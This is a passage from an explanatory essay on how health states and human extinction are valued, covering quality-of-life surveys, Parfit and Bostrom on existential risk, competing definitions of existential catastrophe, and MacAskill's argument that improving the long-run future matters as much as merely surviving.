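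The values also affect how much survival counts relative to quality of life. If the value of a poor state of health rises from 0.1 to 0.3, an extra year in that state is worth three times as much, but the gain from curing it for a year falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The average across all states is 0.322 in the new set and 0.137 in the old one. Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 NICE decisions with the new values. The QALY gains from cancer drugs, which mostly lengthen life, rose by 12.5% on average, while the gains from non-cancer treatments that improve quality of life without extending life fell by 37.5%. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, according to a post for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*).

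### What seriously ill patients say

Most people in these interviews have to imagine being very ill. Emily Rubin, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues asked a simpler question of 180 seriously ill hospital inpatients in Philadelphia between July 2015 and March 2016, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016. All the patients were 60 or older and had advanced cancer, serious heart failure or severe lung disease, according to the Pennsylvania Gazette.

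The patients rated ten states on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* gives the shares who rated a state as equal to death or worse:

- bowel and bladder incontinence: 68.9%
- needing a breathing machine to live: 67.2%
- needing care around the clock: 53.9%.

Over half also gave one of these two ratings to being confused all the time, being unable to leave bed and depending on a feeding tube, according to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*. Fewer than 5% thought using a wheelchair was worse than death, and more than three quarters rated constant moderate pain as better than death. The patients seem to have feared dependence and loss of control more than moderate pain, although the survey didn't ask them for reasons.

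These percentages combine patients who thought a state was worse than death with patients who thought it was about as bad. Patients can also rate a state without deciding what they would do to avoid it, so questions about treatment come closer to a real choice. In an older study, *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, 98.7% of participants would accept a treatment with few side effects if it restored their current health and they would die without it. Of these, 74.4% would refuse it if they would survive with severe physical impairment, and 88.8% if they would survive with severe cognitive impairment. The risk of these impairments also deterred more people from treatment than the risk of death did.

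Whether people rate a health state as worse than death can depend a good deal on the circumstances they imagine. *Does context matter?* asked people in Australia, Ireland and the UK to value EQ-5D-5L health states. Without any further context, the UK answers implied that 12.2% of the states were worse than dead. The share rose to 24.6% when people were asked to imagine having three months to live and limited support. It also roughly doubled in Australia and nearly tripled in Ireland, where it started lower. Other people may therefore be able to change some of what makes a state worse than death, such as how much help the patient gets.

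The answers about brain damage are the hardest to interpret. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, 53.6% of people answering from an adult's perspective could think of a state so bad that they would choose immediate death, and most of them described a vegetative state or severe brain damage. But a person who never feels anything again isn't suffering, so on Nagel's view a permanent coma should be about as bad as death, not worse. People may be thinking of their families or of how they want to be remembered. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss* warns that people who call such a state worse than death may not literally mean that the patient would be better off dead.

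### Adaptation and the disability critique

People may be bad at predicting what life with illness or disability is like. Rubin raises this possibility about her own results in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a research centre at her university. Most of her patients weren't in the states they were rating. When people imagine incontinence, they may think about nothing else and forget that the rest of life would go on. They may also underestimate how well they would adapt.

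In a newer patient study, *Measuring patients’ medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, only 2.5% of participants said that life in their current health was barely livable or not livable at all. When they imagined various serious impairments, between 60.5% and 69.3% said so. The imagined states were probably worse than their own, so this doesn't prove that they misjudged them. Better evidence comes from people who live with a condition that others dread. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 people who answered the question about wellbeing, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. The happy share may be too high, because nearly half of those invited didn't reply and the survey couldn't include people who had already died. Even so, it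 is hard to believe that the condition is always worse than death.

Elizabeth Barnes, a disabled philosopher, argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that a physical disability makes a person different but not, by itself, worse off, and that much of the harm comes from how society treats disabled people. John Harris, a British bioethicist, argued in the 1980s that using QALYs penalises people twice for bad luck. If a disabled woman's health has a value of 0.6, saving her life for ten years counts as 6 QALYs, while doing the same for a healthy woman counts as 10. For a patient in the worst EQ-5D-5L state, ten more years would count as a loss of 5.67 QALYs, even if she wanted to live. That value comes from the average answer of 1,200 people, which seems a poor reason to overrule her.

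But it would be just as wrong to overrule someone who lives in a terrible state and wants to die. Eighteen of Bruno's respondents were unhappy, and their lives were no better because the other 47 were happy. Adaptation also varies with the condition. People can learn to use a wheelchair and find new things to enjoy, but severe pain may leave them little attention for anything else. A torturer can prevent adaptation by changing what he does whenever the victim gets used to it.

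Nagel's brain-injured adult is perfectly content but has still suffered a terrible loss. He isn't better off dead, because his remaining life contains pleasure and no distress. Adaptation can therefore be a good reason to raise a state's rating above 0 without being a reason to call the state harmless.

### From a person to a civilisation

The interviews and surveys support the claim that many people, including some who are seriously ill, would give up healthy years or refuse treatment to avoid certain states. They may misjudge particular states, but for death to be the worst outcome for everyone, they would all have to be wrong about every state, which the example of torture makes very unlikely.

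Inferring anything about humanity's future from these interviews is much harder. A person who chooses immediate death over ten years of extreme illness expects the rest of the world to carry on without her. She might still not want humanity to die out, even if everyone faced the same illness. Some people might also endure a terrible life in the hope that their grandchildren would have better ones. No interviewer asked about a permanent dictatorship, which would take that hope away.

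The EQ-5D would also miss much of what could be wrong with such a future. A prisoner who can walk, wash and do his daily work, and who feels no pain or anxiety, would score 1. People who had known only life under a dictatorship might be quite cheerful. Their cheerfulness would be evidence that their lives were better than nothing but, as with the contented adult, it would not be evidence that they had lost nothing of value.

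At the other extreme, the lead-time method gives the same score, −1, to everyone who would rather die now than have ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones, even though one of them might accept the bad years after twelve healthy ones and another might refuse them even after a thousand. That difference hardly matters for pricing a cancer drug, but it could determine whether a small chance of a future full of torture outweighs a large chance of a good one.

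## Extinction as the loss of a future

On the deprivation account, a death is bad because of the good life it takes away. The British philosopher Derek Parfit judged the end of humanity in a similar way in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone agrees that peace is the best of these outcomes and killing everyone is the worst. Parfit asked which is greater, the difference between the first two outcomes or the difference between the last two.

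Parfit expected most people to say that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds another 80 million. Judged by deaths alone, the first difference is 99 times greater, but Parfit thought the second was far greater. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The 80 million survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and nearly all of civilised history might still lie ahead of their descendants.

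This reasoning assumes that the survivors recover. If they all starved within a few decades, the smaller war would be almost as bad as the larger one. The reasoning also assumes that the future would be worth having, which people with suffering-focused views doubt.

### From Parfit's wars to existential risk

Bostrom estimated how many future lives the larger war would prevent. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, which is more than a million for every person alive today.

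If extinction is so bad because it destroys the future, then anything else that permanently ruined the future would be bad for the same reason. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. For a single person, his worst category includes permanent severe brain injury and life in prison as well as death, because each ends the person's chance of the life they hoped for. An existential risk is the equivalent for humanity, threatening either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

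By 2013, Bostrom had divided existential risks into four classes. They rely on the idea of technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible:

- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never gets there, perhaps because civilisation collapses and never recovers.
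- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity gets there, but in a dismal form that nobody can repair.
- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic don't belong in any of these classes. Bostrom called such disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because they did not destroy humanity's long-term prospects. He did not deny that they were terrible for the people who lived through them.

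### "Astronomical Waste" and Maxipok

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that nobody ever leaves the Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With very advanced technology, a computer powered by one star could carry out about 10⁴² operations a second.
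3. A human brain carries out about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people.
4. All the stars together could support 10³⁸ people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10³⁸ lives.

For people who doubt that a computer simulation could be conscious, Bostrom gives a figure based on 10 billion biological humans around each star, which still comes to more than ten trillion potential lives lost every second.

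Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about whether humanity gets to settle the stars than about when, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a small part of the time available. If the future could last a billion years, waiting ten million years would lose 1% of it. Adding one percentage point to the risk of losing the whole future would be about as bad. People now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction rather than from delay, according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*.

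Bostrom says the argument works even if friendship, noble character and beauty matter as well as pleasure, provided that a good life doesn't count for less because many other people have one or because it is lived in the distant future.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It applies to people who want to help humanity as a whole, and he accepts that there are other moral aims. He distinguishes it from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because some risk of extinction will always remain, the worst case is always that humanity is about to end, so maximin would favour whatever is best on that assumption, such as enjoying the time left. MacAskill criticises maxipok for treating all OK outcomes alike.

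The large numbers can lead to strange advice. On the Earth-only figure, lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives, so it is better than saving a million people for certain. But nobody could tell whether a project had lowered the risk by that much or raised it. Bostrom acknowledges that theories which add up value in this way have unresolved problems with tiny probabilities. The case for Maxipok is much stronger if the risk is large and people can noticeably reduce it. He reports that typical estimates of total existential risk this century were 10–20%, though they relied heavily on subjective judgement. Cutting a 10% risk to 9% would be important even to someone who distrusts calculations with tiny probabilities.

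### Ord's other grounds for concern

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the argument to more readers. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He agrees with Parfit and Bostrom about the value of the future, but according to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, he also bases the case for preventing catastrophe on the present, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance.

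The appeal to the present is the simplest, since a catastrophe that causes extinction could kill everyone now alive. Ord's appeal to the past draws on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. People today inherited farming, medicine and writing from generations they can't repay, but they can pass them on. The argument from virtue is that a civilisation that risks its whole future for a brief thrill may lack prudence, much as a reckless teenager does.

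The cosmic significance of human extinction depends on whether there is other intelligent life. If there is none, our extinction might leave a universe in which nobody ever again acts for a moral reason or admires a galaxy. Discovering a flourishing alien civilisation would considerably weaken this reason for preventing extinction, but it would not change what people owe their ancestors.

These grounds also have different implications for the virus that makes everyone infertile. The virus kills nobody, so the appeal to present deaths doesn't apply, but humanity would still fail to pass on what it inherited.

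On Bostrom's figures, the supercluster could hold 10²⁹ times as many people at once as the Earth, but the possibility of settling the supercluster doesn't make any of the four extra grounds that much stronger. These grounds can make preventing extinction very important, but they don't support Bostrom's advice to utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

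### What should count as an existential catastrophe

Defining existential catastrophe as extinction has the advantage that people with very different values could agree on whether it had happened. But this definition leaves out a permanent world dictatorship. Greaves examines several broader definitions, and her examples show that the choice of definition affects which events people would try to prevent.

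One option is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that in fact leads to the loss of most of the future's value. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes whom the stranger meets, and a century later one of the stranger's descendants becomes a permanent world dictator. On this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe, which is an odd thing to call it. Greaves thinks we could accept this result, since nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and the definition wouldn't lead anyone to spend money on preventing such help.

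Expected value avoids the problem because it averages over what might happen, weighted by probability. On this approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value before − expected value after > *α* × (expected value before − value if humanity painlessly died out now),

where *α* is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, the future has an expected value of 0.4 and *α* is 90%. An event must then lower the expected value by more than 0.36. A dictatorship worth 0.01, with a 1% chance of falling and restoring the old prospects, has an expected value of about 0.014. It lowers the expected value by 0.386, so it counts.

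Bostrom and Ord both write about lost potential instead. The dictatorship doesn't destroy potential under either of two definitions. If potential means the best future still possible, it survives because there is still a 1% chance of escape. If it means what we could expect from humanity acting as well as possible from now on, it survives because people who acted that well would dismantle the regime. Greaves concludes that "potential" is most useful when it amounts to expected value.

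A definition based on expected value can wrongly count a discovery as a catastrophe. Suppose the subjects of a dictatorship learn that it has always been impossible to overthrow. Their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the catastrophe happened when the regime took over. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what an event would bring about rather than what it would reveal. The discovery doesn't make the regime any more permanent, so it isn't a second catastrophe.

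An expected-value definition also blurs the line between preventing disasters and making good things happen. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of creating institutions that would make the future worth 0.8, and otherwise the future will be worth 0.02. The expected value is 0.41, and it drops by 95% if the attempt fails. The failure then qualifies as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies and nothing gets worse than it is today, so work on those institutions counts as reducing existential risk.

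### Do the definitions hide a moral view?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), both then researchers in the field, object that definitions of existential risk based on value or potential build in a moral view that most people don't share. Their example is a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years, without major technological progress. This would be permanent stagnation under Bostrom's classification, and therefore an existential catastrophe.

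Parfit described a billion years on Earth as an enormous prize. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans throughout the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life, which is 10¹⁶ times as many as a population of a billion would have in a billion years on Earth. If value is proportional to years of life, a billion good years on Earth would achieve so little of the possible value that it would be scarcely better than extinction tonight. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the assumption that value is proportional to years of life.

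Ord's definition looks more neutral because he leaves "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a long time reflecting on which future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell which risks threaten humanity's potential until they know what that potential is. They also object that nobody has said how large or permanent a loss must be to count. They recommend studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different futures.

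People don't need to agree on the best future to agree that some events would ruin most of the good ones. Cremer and Kemp grant that almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good options. A definition that covers only extinction would avoid controversial values, but it would also leave out a dictatorship. Greaves suggests keeping a value-laden definition and using it to identify events, such as a lock-in caused by AI, that scientists can then study in more neutral terms.

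Bostrom was also fairly open about his assumptions. In 2002 he wrote that if it were better not to exist, humanity's voluntary extinction shouldn't count as a disaster. The objection is more convincing against a single figure for existential risk, such as Ord's one in six. Readers may take that figure to be the chance that everyone dies, but it also includes collapses and dystopias whose badness depends partly on Ord's values.

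### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) separates two things that could be bad about extinction. Going Extinct is the process by which humanity dies out, and Being Extinct is the condition afterwards, in which nobody exists. Parfit and Bostrom think Being Extinct is a great loss in itself. Torres thinks only Going Extinct can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it involves.

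On Torres's view, there would be nothing bad about extinction if everyone freely decided not to have children. Torres imagines a superintelligence that brings this about by giving people good philosophical arguments. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

A painless overnight extinction is harder to judge, because how bad it is depends on whether death harms the person who dies. If Epicurus was right that it doesn't, someone who cares only about Going Extinct has no reason to object. On the deprivation account, the extinction harms eight billion people by depriving them of the rest of their lives.

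The disagreement can also affect which wars a government should try hardest to prevent. Suppose it can either lower the chance of the war that kills 99% by 11 percentage points or lower the chance of the war that kills everyone by 10 points. The first option saves about 870 million lives on average, and the second saves 800 million. Someone who counts only present deaths should choose the first, but Parfit would choose the second, as long as the survivors of the smaller war would probably recover.

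People who think that only Going Extinct is bad can still care about preventing extinction. Torres wants strong measures against any catastrophe that could kill everyone, and adds that extinction could cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't. People in a crisis often comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. The last generation couldn't say that, and many of them might despair. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated that in a sudden extinction, each person then alive would lose about 40 years of life on average. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh that loss case by case against the harm done by world poverty, hunger and disease, unless people alive today have some chance of enjoying the far better future themselves.

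### The objection that nobody is harmed

The usual reason for thinking that Being Extinct isn't bad is that it has no victims. Nagel's account of death doesn't undermine this reasoning, because someone who dies at 25 was a real person who lost decades of life, while a child who is never conceived isn't a person who has missed out.

Two philosophers whom Torres discusses reach similar conclusions. Jan Narveson thinks we have a duty to make people happy but no duty to create happy people, and therefore no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist can't reject anything, so she thinks causing extinction is wrong only if it harms the interests of people who do exist.

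Parfit argued against the idea that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Suppose people today use up the world's resources, so that life in three hundred years is much harder than it would have been. Their choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after three centuries everyone alive may be someone who wouldn't have existed if people had saved the resources. If these future people's lives are worth living, the choice has made none of them worse off. Yet it seems clearly worse than saving the resources.

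This is a good reason to give up the strict claim that whatever is bad must be bad for someone, but it doesn't show that Being Extinct is bad. Someone could think that if there are people in three hundred years, it is better if they live well, without thinking that there ought to be any people.

Samuel Scheffler explains why extinction matters without adding up possible happy lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Many people would probably lose interest in things they now care about, such as looking for a cure for cancer. Scheffler concludes that people's projects depend more than they realise on others living after them. He also argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. In a passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler lists things that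 would disappear with humanity, including singing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes.

The thirty-day example mainly shows that the prospect of extinction would be bad for people who know about it. It doesn't explain what is bad about an extinction that nobody foresees. Scheffler's point about valuing explains this better, because someone who loves music has a reason to want it to continue even if she would never find out that it had stopped. But wanting something to last doesn't prove that its end would be a moral disaster, since people also want their favourite restaurant to last.

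Johann Frick makes a stronger claim in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017). He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to keep humanity in existence, rather than to create as many happy lives as possible. Similarly, a museum with a great painting has a reason to protect it but no reason to fill a warehouse with copies. Sceptics will ask why humanity as a whole should have value beyond that of the people in it. But many people feel that something is lost when a language dies out, even if its last speakers led happy lives.

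Scheffler's and Frick's arguments can both support Parfit's judgement about the two wars, since 80 million survivors could carry on humanity and most of what people value. They give much less support to settling 10¹³ stars, because a billion good years on Earth looks like a success if the aim is to preserve humanity rather than multiply it.

### What people say about Parfit's comparison

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with him. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% rather than 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between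 the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The experiments involved 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Each person saw one randomly chosen version, which for the students was either the basic one or the one with a very good future. The table gives the shares who found extinction uniquely bad.

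| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survival leads to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

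Parfit's guess was right for the basic version. Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the immediate deaths and forget about the long term. The results for the zebra and sterility versions fit this explanation, because these versions make the immediate harm to humans less vivid or remove the killing. However, the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. The reminder alone roughly doubled the share in both countries.

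The version with the very good future had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. Participants read about a world without war, crime or sadness, and also read that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Some may have responded to the loss of culture, as Scheffler would, rather than to the loss of future people's happiness.

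The researchers also tested 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. They may prioritise this cause because they already agreed with Parfit, or they may agree with him because they have thought about the question for longer. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the experiments, Schubert (2019) concludes that most other people's views may be relatively unstable. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 23% as settled public opposition to Parfit, or the 77% as support for him.

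People can also think extinction is bad without making its prevention their top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of participants in their American and Chinese surveys called extinction within a century bad. When Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In one survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to reach 30% for prevention to become the highest priority. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by stakes, as Bostrom does, didn't change their priorities.

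The reasons they most strongly endorsed for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The loss of progress is close to Ord's concern with the past, and the pain of the dying is part of what Torres means by Going Extinct.

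## Making the future good, not only making it last

Bostrom's Maxipok treats every future that avoids existential catastrophe as OK, whether it is barely decent or close to ideal. In August 2025, Forethought published a series of essays arguing that Maxipok overlooks most of what is at stake. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. The first essay, *Introducing Better Futures* by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), describes two ways to improve the long-run future. Surviving means avoiding catastrophes this century that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing means making the future better if humanity avoids them. MacAskill thinks the two deserve roughly equal priority.

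Surviving requires more than staying alive, because it excludes permanent disempowerment. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) counts a catastrophe as a failure to Survive if it locks humanity into a future within 0.001 of extinction, on the scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

### Surviving times Flourishing

The expected value of the future is roughly the product of three things: the chance that humanity Survives this century, the chance that it then lasts through later centuries, and the average value of the future if it does both. MacAskill assumes that people today can't affect the second factor. It therefore scales every option equally, and we can ignore it when we compare options. Writing *S* for Surviving and *F* for Flourishing, this leaves

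expected value ≈ *S* × *F*.

Suppose that *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, which is close to what MacAskill believes:

- As things stand, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- If people removed all risk of catastrophe, it would be worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02.
- If people left the risk alone but made every Surviving future as good as the best feasible one, it would be worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72.

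The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk.

In general, the ratio is *S*/(1 − *S*) multiplied by (1 − *F*)/*F*, which here is 4 × 9. It equals 1 when *S* and *F* are the same, so Flourishing is the bigger problem whenever *F* is lower than *S*. The first four rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the last is for someone much more pessimistic about surviving AI.

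| *S* | *F* | Size of the Flourishing problem relative to the Surviving problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

MacAskill's best guess, allowing for uncertainty, is a ratio of around 100. He assumes throughout that *F* is positive, but some people who worry about s-risks doubt this.

He also argues that saving the world may be worth less than the average value of *F*, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 0.19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 0.01 and a 38% risk. On average, *F* is 0.1 and the risk is 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance they are in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 0.019 on average.

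This effect could also go the other way. If computers can do far more with the same hardware than people realise, an AI takeover is more likely, but the best futures may also contain more value. MacAskill thinks this second effect is weaker, but calls the question debatable.

A pandemic that kills every human but spares other animals might also be less of a loss than it seems. The Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. The pandemic would still be just as terrible for the people it killed, and the new species might have values we would find appalling.

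### From scale to priority

The figure of 36 compares the value of solving each problem completely, which nobody knows how to do. To decide what to work on, we need to know how much a given effort would achieve. Suppose a team could lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 0.0001 if *F* is 0.1. To do as much good by improving Flourishing, the team would have to raise *F* from 0.1 to 0.100125. That increase is small, but nobody knows how to tell whether a project has achieved it.

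MacAskill guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. People don't want to die, so they will probably spend more on preventing catastrophes as the danger becomes clearer. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that kills every American would prevent about 340,000 deaths on average, so it would be worth well over $1 trillion. Very few people care as much about whether a distant galaxy is put to good use.

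But an issue that is neglected because people don't care about it may be hard to make progress on. MacAskill says that if his case fails, it probably fails here. People may even resist some improvements, such as rights for digital minds that they would rather own. Rules about AI rights or outer space also often need international agreement, whereas a single company or country can stockpile masks or fund AI safety research. Some of these issues will arise only after AI has become very capable. By then, AI systems may do the research better, and much of the early work may be irrelevant. If superintelligence arrives within three years, a new field may not have time to achieve anything.

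MacAskill also gives some reasons for optimism. Work on preventing AI takeover looked hopeless ten years ago, and people have since found useful things to do. Hardly anyone has a stake in the rules for distant star systems yet, so sensible proposals might meet little opposition.

People often rank problems by multiplying their scale, neglectedness and tractability. On MacAskill's guesses for the first two, Flourishing leads Surviving by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He says that problems that seem at all tractable often differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. Taken literally, these numbers put Flourishing at least ten times ahead, but he concludes only that the two are comparable priorities. This caution seems right, because the neglectedness figure is a rough guess and the scale figure depends heavily on *F*.

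### Why a wonderful future might score 0.1 or less

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could fall far short of the best feasible future, even though most people would be delighted with it.

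One reason is the number of galaxies that humanity could affect, which is about 20 billion. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, even a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, and its people might not feel that anything was missing.

The other reason is that people could make a serious moral mistake without noticing. If people own digital minds as they now own software, they may treat vast numbers of them badly. If digital minds get the vote, they may soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Future people might also fill the universe with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships and learn nothing. Whether this would be close to ideal or almost worthless depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers have argued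 about for over two thousand years. Settling other stars could be a huge achievement, or it could destroy an enormous nature reserve. Often, no choice is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors each score 0.9, the future's value is about 0.59. If one of them falls to 0.05, the value drops to about 0.03. If the five scores are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each averages 0.5 but their product averages 1/32.

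If we multiply the five factors, a future with four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 is worth about 0.03. If we average them, it is worth 0.73. Multiplying is plausible for some combinations; freedom, for example, is worth little to people in constant agony. It is less plausible for others, since a happy, free civilisation in which everyone has similar tastes still seems to have most of what matters.

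### Would people find their way there?

An outcome that would almost never arise by chance can still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of arranging metal produce an aeroplane, but many aeroplanes exist because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether people would similarly aim for the best futures, or at least reach them by bargaining.

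People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for, and their answers may differ much more. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes one disagreement that could grow in this way. Some people think a great future must be recognisably human, while others think it must look radically different from humanity today, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to prevent obvious AI catastrophes, but they disagree profoundly about what should come next.

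Superintelligent advisers could help people reason better about ethics, but people might not want to follow the advice. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that a million years of reflection would convince them to give the money to strangers. Great wealth might make people more generous, since nobody can enjoy a billion houses, but people can also want a billion galaxies for themselves, or a billion temples to a god who doesn't exist. Forethought roughly estimates that billionaires now give away only about 6% of what they could earn each year on their wealth.

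Trade is more promising, because people with different values don't have to agree. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. This wouldn't work for two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with something different. People could also use threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless animal lovers hand over their resources. And if a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody with the right values to trade with.

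As he has worked through these arguments, MacAskill has raised his estimate of *F* from below 1% in 2022 to around 10%, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10%. With *S* at 0.8, the ratio is 396 if *F* is 1% and 36 if *F* is 10%, so the increase reduced the apparent size of the problem about elevenfold.

### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks committing to a blueprint now would be a great mistake, since we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views would flourish, many possible futures would still be open, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection.

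A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* doubts that people should steer towards a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. The reader replies that, by their own account, the ship will probably miss, so it might be better to improve the ship and head for waters that are reliably good. Viatopia partly answers this objection, because low risk and careful decisions would be useful even if nobody ever found the island. The disagreement remains when the two aims conflict. Suppose people can choose between a guaranteed future worth 0.1 and a gamble with a 15% chance of the best feasible future and an 85% chance of extinction. The gamble scores higher on *F* and *S* combined, but most people would surely take the guarantee.

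### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Guive Assadi challenge Maxipok directly in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They split the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing useful, and *K*₀ the average value of the future if we avoid it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if we take the action. The action changes the expected value of the future by

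(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of the future by 5%.

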